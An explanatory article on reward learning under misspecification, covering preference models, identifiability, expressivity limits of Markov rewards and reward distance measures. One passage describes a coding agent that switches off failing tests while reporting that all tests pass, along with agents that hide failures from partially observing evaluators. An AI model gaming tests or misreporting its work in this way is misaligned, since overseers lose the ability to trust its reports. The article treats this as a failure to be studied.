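# Learning human values when the true reward is outside the model class

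## What it means for the true reward to be missing

Reward learning tries to infer a rule for scoring outcomes from what people do or choose, so that a machine can then optimise the score. Engineers turned to it because such rules are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a robot helping in a home and a car in a busy city, and lists programs that earned high scores by exploiting flaws in a simulator or by leaving a game early to avoid losing points. With reward learning, engineers no longer write the rule themselves, but they still decide the set of candidate rules from which the method picks. The usual guarantees assume that the right rule is in that set, but the method returns a rule even when it isn't.

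### Rewards and the evidence about them

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the world is in a state $s$, an agent takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function $r$ gives each such step a number, with higher meaning better. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later, so a run of steps, or trajectory, earns the return

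$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 percent as much as the same reward now. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and $J(\pi)$ is its average return. An optimal policy has the highest possible $J$.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward $r$ and an algorithm searches for a good policy. In reward learning, nobody can write down the true reward $r^*$, which would express what the person values, so the method must rely on indirect evidence about it. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it for tasks such as walking or driving, which people do easily but would struggle to score. Preference learning uses comparisons, in which a person picks the better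 of two trajectories or two answers to a question. Comparisons demand less of the person than demonstrations do, because the person need not be able to perform the task.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with preference learning, which fits a reward model to the comparisons, and then trains a policy to score well on that model. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, so there is typically only one step and no future reward to discount.

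### Four models of how people choose

Demonstrations and comparisons contain no reward numbers, so a method that infers reward from behaviour needs a human model, which is an assumed rule linking a person's reward to their actions or choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "behavioural model" and identify three that account for most work on demonstrations. All three start from the value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the best return a person could still expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

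The simplest model has the person act optimally, taking only actions that maximise $Q^*(s,a)$. One slip by the demonstrator is then enough to rule out the correct reward. Boltzmann rationality softens this:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The person might take any action, but better actions are more likely. At $\beta = 0$, the person acts at random. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person takes the better one 73 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99 percent of the time at $\beta = 5$.

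The maximum causal entropy model has the person maximise return plus a bonus for randomness,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The solution looks like the Boltzmann formula, $P(a \mid s) \propto \exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha)$, with a different notion of value inside it:

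$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big].$$

$Q^*$ is the value of an action if the person acts perfectly from the next step on, while $Q^{\text{soft}}$ allows for further randomness in later steps. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who chooses a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because mistakes do more harm on the faster route.

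For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Given a prompt $x$ and two answers,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two options have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be chosen. The option with the higher reward is chosen 73 percent of the time if the gap is 1, and 95 percent of the time if the gap is 3. For trajectories, the model compares returns instead of rewards. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still describes this model as a standard but potentially limiting assumption in RLHF.

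With a human model in hand, fitting means choosing the candidate that makes the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the Bradley–Terry version as

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r(x_i, y_i^{l})\big),$$

where $y^w$ is the answer the person picked and $y^l$ the one they turned down. RLHF then trains the policy on the result:

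$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model from which training starts, and the KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training optimises $\hat r$, a proxy reward, and the true reward does not appear in the expression.

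### The reward class

The maximum in the fitting formula runs over the reward class $\mathcal{R}$, the set of all reward functions the method can output. The true reward $r^*$ is realizable if $\mathcal{R}$ contains either $r^*$ or an equivalent function, meaning one that ranks all policies in the same order. For example, doubling every reward leaves the order unchanged. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) states realizability explicitly as a "Reward Class Assumption" and distinguishes it from an alternative assumption that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known set of policies while the reward may be anything.

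A common reward class consists of weighted sums of fixed features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$. The designer chooses the features $\phi$ and fits the weights $\theta$ to data. Many reward models for language have a similar last step. A network turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 in a model such as LLaMA 7B), and a final layer computes their weighted sum. If $r^*$ depends on something that $\phi$ does not encode, no weights will reproduce it. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) cautions that fitting such a layer on top of a frozen network does not establish realizability, and that the approximation error, which is the gap between $r^*$ and the best candidate in the class, need not vanish with more preference data. Extra labels remove only the error that comes from a small sample.

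A reward class and a human model together predict how likely each demonstration or comparison is. The combination is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. "Misspecified" can refer to two different faults, and a third problem produces similar symptoms without misspecification.

### One cup, three troubles

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot carrying a cup. Its owner pushes the arm down to show that the cup should stay close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table.

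Suppose a person pushes down on a robot arm because they want it to carry a cup lower, but the robot's reward model has only two features: the arm's speed and the cup's distance from a laptop on a side counter. No weighting of these features rewards a path for being low, so the reward class lacks the true reward. The robot still has to fit the weights to the push. If the push happened to move the cup a little away from the counter, the weight on laptop distance goes up, and next time the arm swings wide of the laptop at the same height as before. Bayesian methods, which keep a probability for every candidate reward, don't prevent this. Bobu and colleagues point out that such methods treat the push as evidence about which candidate is right without checking whether any of them is. Their remedy is to test for input that every candidate explains badly.

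Even if the robot has the missing feature, so that the true reward (minus the cup's height) belongs to the class, the human model can still be wrong. Suppose the owner compares two clips. In clip A the cup comes down, from 80 centimetres to 70 to 60. In clip B it goes up, from 20 to 30 to 40. The owner picks A because the arm is lowering the cup, as it should. A Bradley–Terry model that adds up the reward in each clip gives A a total of −210 and B a total of −90, and with a weight $\theta$ on lowness the probability of the owner's choice is $\sigma(-120\,\theta)$. To make that choice likely, $\theta$ has to be negative, so the fitted reward favours a high cup. There is evidence that people choose this way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on a 2022 finding that people's choices between clips follow regret, the amount by which a clip falls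 short of the best available behaviour, more closely than they follow summed reward. The paper labels its simulated comparisons by regret, so that its experiments test the repair of a bad reward function separately from the effects of a bad human model.

Finally, suppose the class contains the true reward and the human model is correct, but the laptop is on a shelf 150 centimetres above the table, with the cup moving up and down directly beneath it. When the cup is $h$ centimetres above the table, "stay near the table" gives a reward of $-h$ and "stay away from the laptop" gives $150 - h$. These differ by a constant, so every demonstration of a given length, and every comparison between clips of equal length, has the same probability under both. More data from the same kitchen would not separate them. If the owner then moves the laptop onto the table, maximising the first reward keeps the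 cup low, while maximising the second lifts it away from the laptop. This is a failure of identifiability, the extent to which unlimited data would single out one reward function. It is the normal condition of inverse reinforcement learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" because infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour. Gleave and Toyer add that the differences may matter only in states the demonstrator never visited.

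More data of the same kind solves none of these problems, and each needs a different fix. A missing reward requires new features or a richer class, a wrong human model requires better psychology, and ambiguity requires evidence from a different situation. Theoretical work also tends to treat the problems separately. Skalse and Abate's main results cover wrong human models and ambiguity but allow every possible reward function as a candidate, so the true reward is never missing in their analysis.

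In practice, these problems can hide one another. If the model again lacks the table feature and the laptop stays on its shelf, "stay away from the laptop" predicts everything the owner does. The true reward is missing, but the model fits perfectly and isn't even misspecified for data from that kitchen. Bobu and colleagues concede that their own test has a milder version of this problem: a person may want something outside the robot's class while some candidate in the class explains their input fairly well, and richer classes make this more likely.

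### Three ways for a wrong reward to be close

If closeness means predicting the same choices, the laptop reward in that kitchen is as close to the true reward as possible. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the usual measure, accuracy, as the share of answer pairs that the learned reward ranks the same way as the true one. A stricter measure also compares the probabilities of the choices. Doubling a reward changes no ranking, but under Bradley–Terry it raises a 73 percent preference to 88 percent.

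Measuring closeness by how similar two reward functions' numbers are can be badly misleading. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) shows this for the obvious measure, the $L_2$ distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two functions. Multiplying a reward by a large enough positive constant makes the distance between the original and the scaled version as big as one likes, though both order policies the same way. A reward whose numbers are all close to zero is only a tiny distance from its own negative, yet the two put policies in opposite orders.

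Users usually care about behaviour. The regret of a policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for the learned reward is $\max_\pi J^*(\pi) - J^*(\hat\pi)$, where $J^*$ is the return under the true reward. Low regret means that $\hat\pi$ earns nearly as much true reward as the best policy, even though the learned reward is wrong.

A reward model can be highly accurate and still lead to high regret. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers, and a reward model orders 999 of them correctly but gives its top score to the worst one. It ranks 99.8 percent of all pairs correctly, yet a policy that maximises it produces the worst answer every time. The harm depends on how strongly the policy is optimised. Under a heavy KL penalty, the policy stays near the reference policy, which may give the bad answer only one time in a thousand. When further optimisation lowers the true reward, this is called overoptimisation.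 *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a two-point example in which RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training. Skalse and colleagues give the general reason, which is that a test set measures a reward model's accuracy only on the distribution the test set came from, and optimisation moves the policy off that distribution.

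Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give training a nearly flat objective, if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on the training time needed for a fixed gain grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the bound tenfold. In a simplified setting with a separate parameter for each answer, they also prove that a far less accurate reward model can raise the true reward faster than a perfectly accurate one.

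A learned reward can also predict preferences poorly and still produce good behaviour, at least for a while. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If the environment changes and makes A unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

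## Choosing the reward class and what it leaves out

The simplest gap in a reward class is a missing feature, as with the robot that has no feature for the table. A designer who notices the gap can add the feature, but Bobu and colleagues doubt that designers will notice every gap. A user may want the robot to handle fragile objects carefully when it has no model of fragility, and even a complex class may not cover everything people want. Adding features can't fill every gap, because a standard reward scores one step at a time and some goals concern more than one step.

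### Goals that no step-by-step reward can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. They treat a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. In their main definition, a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set earns the highest possible return from the starting state and every other policy earns less. For each kind of task, they prove that there is an environment with a task that no Markov reward expresses.

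Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and sets the light to red or blue on each visit. Its owner wants the rooms to have different colours and doesn't mind which room gets which. The state is just the room the robot is in. Let $r_1(c)$ and $r_2(c)$ be the rewards for setting colour $c$ in rooms 1 and 2. A policy that always chooses $c$ in room 1 and $c'$ in room 2 has the return

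$$V(c,c') = \frac{r_1(c) + \gamma\, r_2(c')}{1-\gamma^2}$$

when it starts in room 1. It follows that

$$V(\text{red},\text{blue}) + V(\text{blue},\text{red}) = V(\text{red},\text{red}) + V(\text{blue},\text{blue}),$$

because both sides contain the same four rewards. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, so no reward expresses the task. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the way actions move the agent doesn't help. Rewarding red in room 1 and blue in room 2 makes one acceptable policy optimal, but it puts the other acceptable policy last.

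A reward can always express a single desired policy. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, it can give +1 for the action the policy takes and −1 for any other. When a person would accept several policies, there may be no suitable reward, depending on the environment. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest always works.

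Abel and colleagues measured how common the problem is by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People's goals are not random sets of policies, so these shares don't show how often real tasks are inexpressible. The test for expressibility is a linear program that runs in polynomial time, but it needs a description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and someone who has to learn the reward doesn't have that list.

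The same algebra applies to a language model whose reward model scores one answer at a time. Suppose two applicants send the same CV under different names, and the employer wants the model to give both the same verdict, whichever it is. Prompts now replace rooms, and verdicts replace colours. The rewards of the two consistent policies again add up to the same total as those of the two inconsistent ones, so the reward model cannot rank both consistent policies above both inconsistent ones.

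### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to put all policies in the right order, not just to have the right optimal policy, because training in a complex environment usually stops short of the optimum.

They prove that, with several objectives, a Markov reward can represent a person's ordering of policies only if that ordering comes from a fixed weighted sum of the objectives. Suppose one delivery route scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, and another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety. A person who judges a policy by its worse score would prefer that the robot toss a coin between the routes, which averages 5 on each objective. But any single reward gives the coin toss the average of the two routes' rewards, so it can't rank the coin toss above both. Apart from degenerate cases, the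 theorem also rules out strict priorities ("safety first, and speed only to break ties") and thresholds ("as fast as possible once safety reaches this level").

Risk aversion is another problem. A person may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that if $\gamma \ge 0.5$ and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, including those a given environment makes impossible, their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant. So no second reward can have a return that is a concave function of the first across all these trajectories. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, and the state may not record that. A suitable second reward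 can sometimes exist if it only has to work for the trajectories that are possible. In one-step RLHF, for example, nothing accumulates, so a designer can apply the concave function directly to each answer's score.

Skalse and Abate call their third family modal tasks, because these tasks concern what an agent *could* do. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the start. A reward can express this in any one environment by penalising every state that has no way back, but no single reward can express it in all environments. If a door opens from both sides in one house and locks behind the robot in another, the same step through it needs a different reward in each house. A reward learned in the first house would therefore be wrong in the second, even if it fitted the first perfectly.

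These results concern exact expression. Skalse and Abate leave open how much regret a person would suffer from the best Markov approximation to such a goal.

### The conditions under which a reward suffices

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a person's preferences over lotteries, where each prize is a finite history of observations and actions. They prove that a Markov reward, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can reproduce those preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

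- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the person prefers.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
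- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical conditions. They guarantee a number $u(h)$ for each whole history $h$. The reward for a step is then the value of the history after the step minus its value before, so it may depend on everything that has happened. With the fifth condition, the reward no longer needs to depend on earlier steps, because $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. For rewards that add up without discounting, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* requires a stronger condition, additivity.

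The preferences of the owner of the two rooms violate the fifth condition. The owner prefers blue in room 2 if room 1 was red, and red if room 1 was blue. The first step therefore reverses the preference, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. If the state also records the last colour, a reward for changing colour expresses the goal. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general version, in which a small machine attached to the reward keeps track of relevant events. In its mining example, reaching the marketplace gives a reward of 1 if the agent collected gold earlier and 1.1 if it collected platinum.

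Goals with a constraint on an average violate independence, and memory doesn't fix that. Suppose a taxi must have an average safety score of at least 0 and should otherwise be as fast as possible. Driving fast scores 10 for speed and −1 for safety, driving carefully scores 5 and 0, and staying parked scores 0 and 1. Careful driving is preferable to fast driving because fast driving breaks the constraint. An even mixture of fast driving and staying parked scores 5 and 0, while an even mixture of careful driving and staying parked scores 2.5 and 0.5. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the one with fast driving is now preferable, which reverses the original preference.

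### Preferences that form a cycle

For language models, transitivity has received the most attention. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a reward can score the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Every labeller is consistent, and the cycle comes from pooling people who disagree. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), human preferences also cycle when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

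Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that if at least three labellers draw their rankings from a standard family of random models, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. They conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully capture human preferences. This is correct under their assumptions, but a single cycle among thousands of answers is enough to establish it, and the theorem does not estimate how many pairs a good reward would rank incorrectly. Their random models also keep the quality of all answers within fixed bounds, which makes closely matched pairs common.

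According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model can fit preferences exactly if and only if their log odds add up to zero around every loop. This is a stricter condition than having no majority cycles. For example, if people choose A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time, each with log odds of 1, the model fits only if they choose A over C 88 percent of the time. If they do so only 73 percent of the time, a reward can rank the three answers correctly but can't match the probabilities.

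Some recent models don't assign each answer a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that represents each answer by a vector and computes a preference from each pair of vectors, so it can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. With such a cycle, there may be no best answer to train a policy toward.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask whether finer features help a reward model. They split the model's excess prediction loss exactly into the information lost when different answers have the same features, and the gap between the preferences that remain visible and what a single score can reproduce. Under their assumptions, finer features shrink the first part but raise a lower bound on the second by exposing more cycles. In the three-answer cycle, a model with the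 same features for A and C predicts 50 percent for every pair. A model with different features for all three does no better, because its best fit gives them equal scores. The first model's loss comes from the missing information, and the second's from the limits of a single score.

In the paper's experiments on three real preference datasets, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. The increase in loss beyond that number points to limited data or imperfect training. Cycles alone can't explain it. As long as the finer features include the coarser ones, every earlier reward is still available, so the lowest achievable loss can't rise.

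### What a large network contains

Modern reward models are large neural networks, and a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function of its input text if the whole network is trainable. This holds even though the final layer usually receives only the network's representation of the last token, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes. The network also needs no extra memory for a conversation's history if the prompt contains that history. A common reply to worries about the reward class is that, given this capacity, the true reward must be in the class or very close to it.

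A larger network, however, still gives the same score to two situations that produce the same text, because the text is its only input. Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests pass. During data collection, the report is honest four times out of five, and the other time the agent has switched off the failing tests. If honest success is worth 1 and concealed failure −1, a model fitted to the real outcomes by least squares gives the report 0.6. A policy can then earn 0.6 by switching off the tests every time, while the true reward falls to −1.

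Often the human evaluator can't see the difference either. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses RLHF with evaluators who observe only part of what happens, and its examples include an agent that hides its failures. If the evaluator's observations are a fixed function of what happens, the optimal policies under RLHF maximise the return as it appears to the evaluator. This equals the true return if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons about it by Bayes' rule, but that is a demanding assumption for a human labeller.

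Even when a class contains the true reward, the training data may not be enough to identify it. The class also contains many functions that agree with the true reward on the training comparisons and disagree elsewhere, and fitting may return any of them. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Models that started from different pretraining runs agreed even less. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on one frozen language model, all with the same data. On each of four test sets, the variance of the ten scores for the same answer averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. A 2-point change can move a predicted preference from 50 to 88 percent. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores would not affect its preferences,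 but such offsets did not account for the variation.

### The price of a wider class

The kitchen robot shows what happens when a designer does add the missing feature. With the laptop back on its shelf, 150 centimetres up, a weight $\theta_T$ on staying near the table and $\theta_L$ on staying away from the laptop give a cup at height $h$ the reward

$$-\theta_T h + \theta_L(150 - h) = 150\,\theta_L - (\theta_T + \theta_L)\,h.$$

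The robot can learn the sum of the weights from the owner's behaviour, but not the individual weights. Suppose the sum is 1. The true reward, with $\theta_T = 1$ and $\theta_L = 0$, is now in the class, but every other pair of weights that sums to 1 fits equally well. If the owner moves the laptop onto the table directly below the cup, the reward becomes $(\theta_L - \theta_T)\,h$. A robot that learned a table weight of 0.9 keeps the cup low, while one that learned 0.1 lifts it. A penalty on squared weights, a common way to break ties, sets both weights to 0.5 and makes the robot indifferent to height.

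By adding the missing feature, the designer has replaced misspecification with ambiguity. This is usually an improvement. No demonstration could teach the robot about the table while the feature was missing, but now a demonstration with the laptop in its new place would settle the weights. Until someone collects that demonstration, the robot's behaviour depends on the tie-breaking rule.

Widening the human model has a similar drawback. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* considers labellers who sometimes fall back on a default, such as preferring concise answers or familiar formats, instead of weighing the content. Suppose they choose the shorter of two answers with log odds of 1. The shorter answer's reward may be higher by 1, or it may be lower by 1 while a habit of choosing short answers adds 2 to the log odds. A plain Bradley–Terry model doesn't include habits, so it counts their effect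 as reward. A model that includes them could be right, but the paper shows that without further restrictions, a continuum of combinations of reward, attention and defaults can explain the choices equally well.

A wide class also makes it harder to notice that the true reward is still missing. Bobu and colleagues expect a robot to need a great many varied corrections before no reward in the class can explain them all.

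## What unlimited data could settle

After its designer added the table feature, the kitchen robot could learn the sum of its two weights but not the individual weights. To see how general this problem is, assume that the human model is exactly right and that data are unlimited, so that a method can recover every choice probability exactly.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed an optimal demonstrator and characterised all the rewards that make the observed policy optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it breaks ties without adding evidence, so it can attribute a strong preference to a person who only slightly prefers one route to another.

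### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

Most of the ambiguity comes from three kinds of change. Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

$$r_2(s,a,s') = r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ on entering a state and loses $\Phi(s')$ on leaving it one step later. Discounting shrinks the later loss to the size of the gain, so the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state is left, and the agent's actions don't affect it.

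Redistribution over next states keeps the average reward of each action the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r_2(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r_1(s,a,s')\big].$$

If an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, redistribution can add 5 to the reward for reaching one and subtract 5 from the reward for reaching the other. It can also assign any reward to a step that never happens. Positive scaling multiplies the reward by a constant, $r_2 = c\,r_1$ with $c > 0$.

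Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment in the same order if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling turns one into the other. They also prove that unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational person leave exactly shaping and redistribution undetermined, and the same holds for the maximum causal entropy model. The data determine the scale if the person's degree of randomness is known, because doubling all rewards would make the person's choices more consistent. Since neither shaping nor redistribution affects the order of policies, a method with the right human model can safely optimise the reward it learns, as long as it stays in the same environment.

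Optimal behaviour is less informative. Two rewards have the same optimal actions under the following condition: there is a function $\psi$ on states such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\big] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under $r_1$. In other words, one can pick any value for each state and then choose rewards so that the optimal actions reach that value and the others fall short by any amount. The data therefore show which actions are best but not how costly a mistake would be, which matters when training stops short of the optimum. Even the best actions are certain only if the demonstrator sometimes takes each of them. When a person always takes the same one of two equally good routes, nothing in the data shows that the other is just as good.

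### Measuring the distance between rewards

A useful distance between rewards should ignore differences that don't affect the order of policies. STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances do this in three steps. They replace each reward with a representative shared by all rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution, divide that representative by its length to remove its scale, and then measure how far apart the results are for two rewards.

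With one state and three actions, the first step subtracts the average. A true reward of $(0,1,2)$ becomes $(-1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$ after the second step. A learned reward of $(0,2,1)$, which swaps the two best actions, becomes $(-1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. Skalse and Abate use half the $L_2$ distance between these two vectors, which is 0.5 here. Rewards that order policies identically are at distance 0, and a reward and its negative are at distance 1.

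The main reason to use such a distance $d$ is its connection to regret. Suppose the learned reward $\hat r$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. The loss in true return from switching to $\pi_2$ then satisfies

$$J^*(\pi_1) - J^*(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J^*(\pi) - \min_\pi J^*(\pi)\big)\, d(r^*, \hat r),$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, that some pair of policies always reaches. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Computing it requires the true reward, so the distance is useful only in theory and in experiments with a known reward.

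### What comparisons add

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to comparisons. It distinguishes whole trajectories, which begin in a starting state, from fragments, which can begin anywhere and be as short as one step. In the table below, "noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model.

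| Unlimited data | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps |
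| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least what noisy ones leave, plus positive scaling |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | What noisy comparisons leave, plus positive scaling |

In theory, noisy comparisons of fragments are the best data in the table, because they determine the reward of every possible step. Suppose a labeller who never errs ranks three trajectories A, B and C, in that order. The labeller might value them at 10, 6 and 0, or at 10, 4 and 0. B is better than an even chance of A or C, which is worth 5, under the first set of values, but worse under the second. Noiseless comparisons can't distinguish the two sets, so they may not even determine the best policy in environments with chance events. If the labeller's choices had Bradley–Terry noise, they would reveal the difference, because B would lose to A more often under the second set. This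 advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and on knowing the probability of each choice exactly.

For a language model that gives one answer per prompt, *IR$^3$* (2026) proves a similar result about rewards inferred by contrasting a trained model's outputs with those of a baseline. The reward is identifiable up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. This constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula and has no effect on training, which compares answers to the same prompt. It does matter when comparing scores across prompts, since we can't tell which answer is better from a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another.

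### A reward that works at only one discount

Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can be serious in another. Suppose a person in state $s_0$ can take one of two actions. Action A ends the episode with a reward of 1. Action B gives a reward of 0 and leads to $s_1$, where the only available action ends the episode with a reward of 1.2. If we shape this reward with a potential of 10 at $s_1$ and 0 elsewhere, using a discount of 0.9, the reward for B becomes $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the reward for the last step becomes $1.2 - 10 = -8.8$. The reward for A stays at 1.

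| Discount | Value of A | Value of B, true reward | Value of B, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 1.092 | 0.992 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

At a discount of 0.9, a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ chooses B 52 percent of the time under either reward, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories can't either. If someone then uses the learned reward at a discount of 0.5, the true reward favours A and the shaped one favours B. Because the example has only one real decision, the STARC distance between the two rewards rises from 0 to its maximum of 1. Even changing the discount from 0.9 to 0.91 reverses which option the shaped reward favours.

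Comparing fragments could distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. If the labeller compares the first step of B with A, they would choose B's step 27 percent of the time under the true reward and more than 99.9 percent of the time under the shaped one. This works only if the labeller judges that step by its immediate reward and ignores where it leads.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the data leave shaping undetermined at one discount, the data can't guarantee even an optimal policy at any other discount, however close, unless actions never affect where the agent goes. They also prove that if the data leave redistribution undetermined, the data can't guarantee an optimal policy once the transition probabilities change in even one state. In both cases, the rewards that fit the data include pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1.

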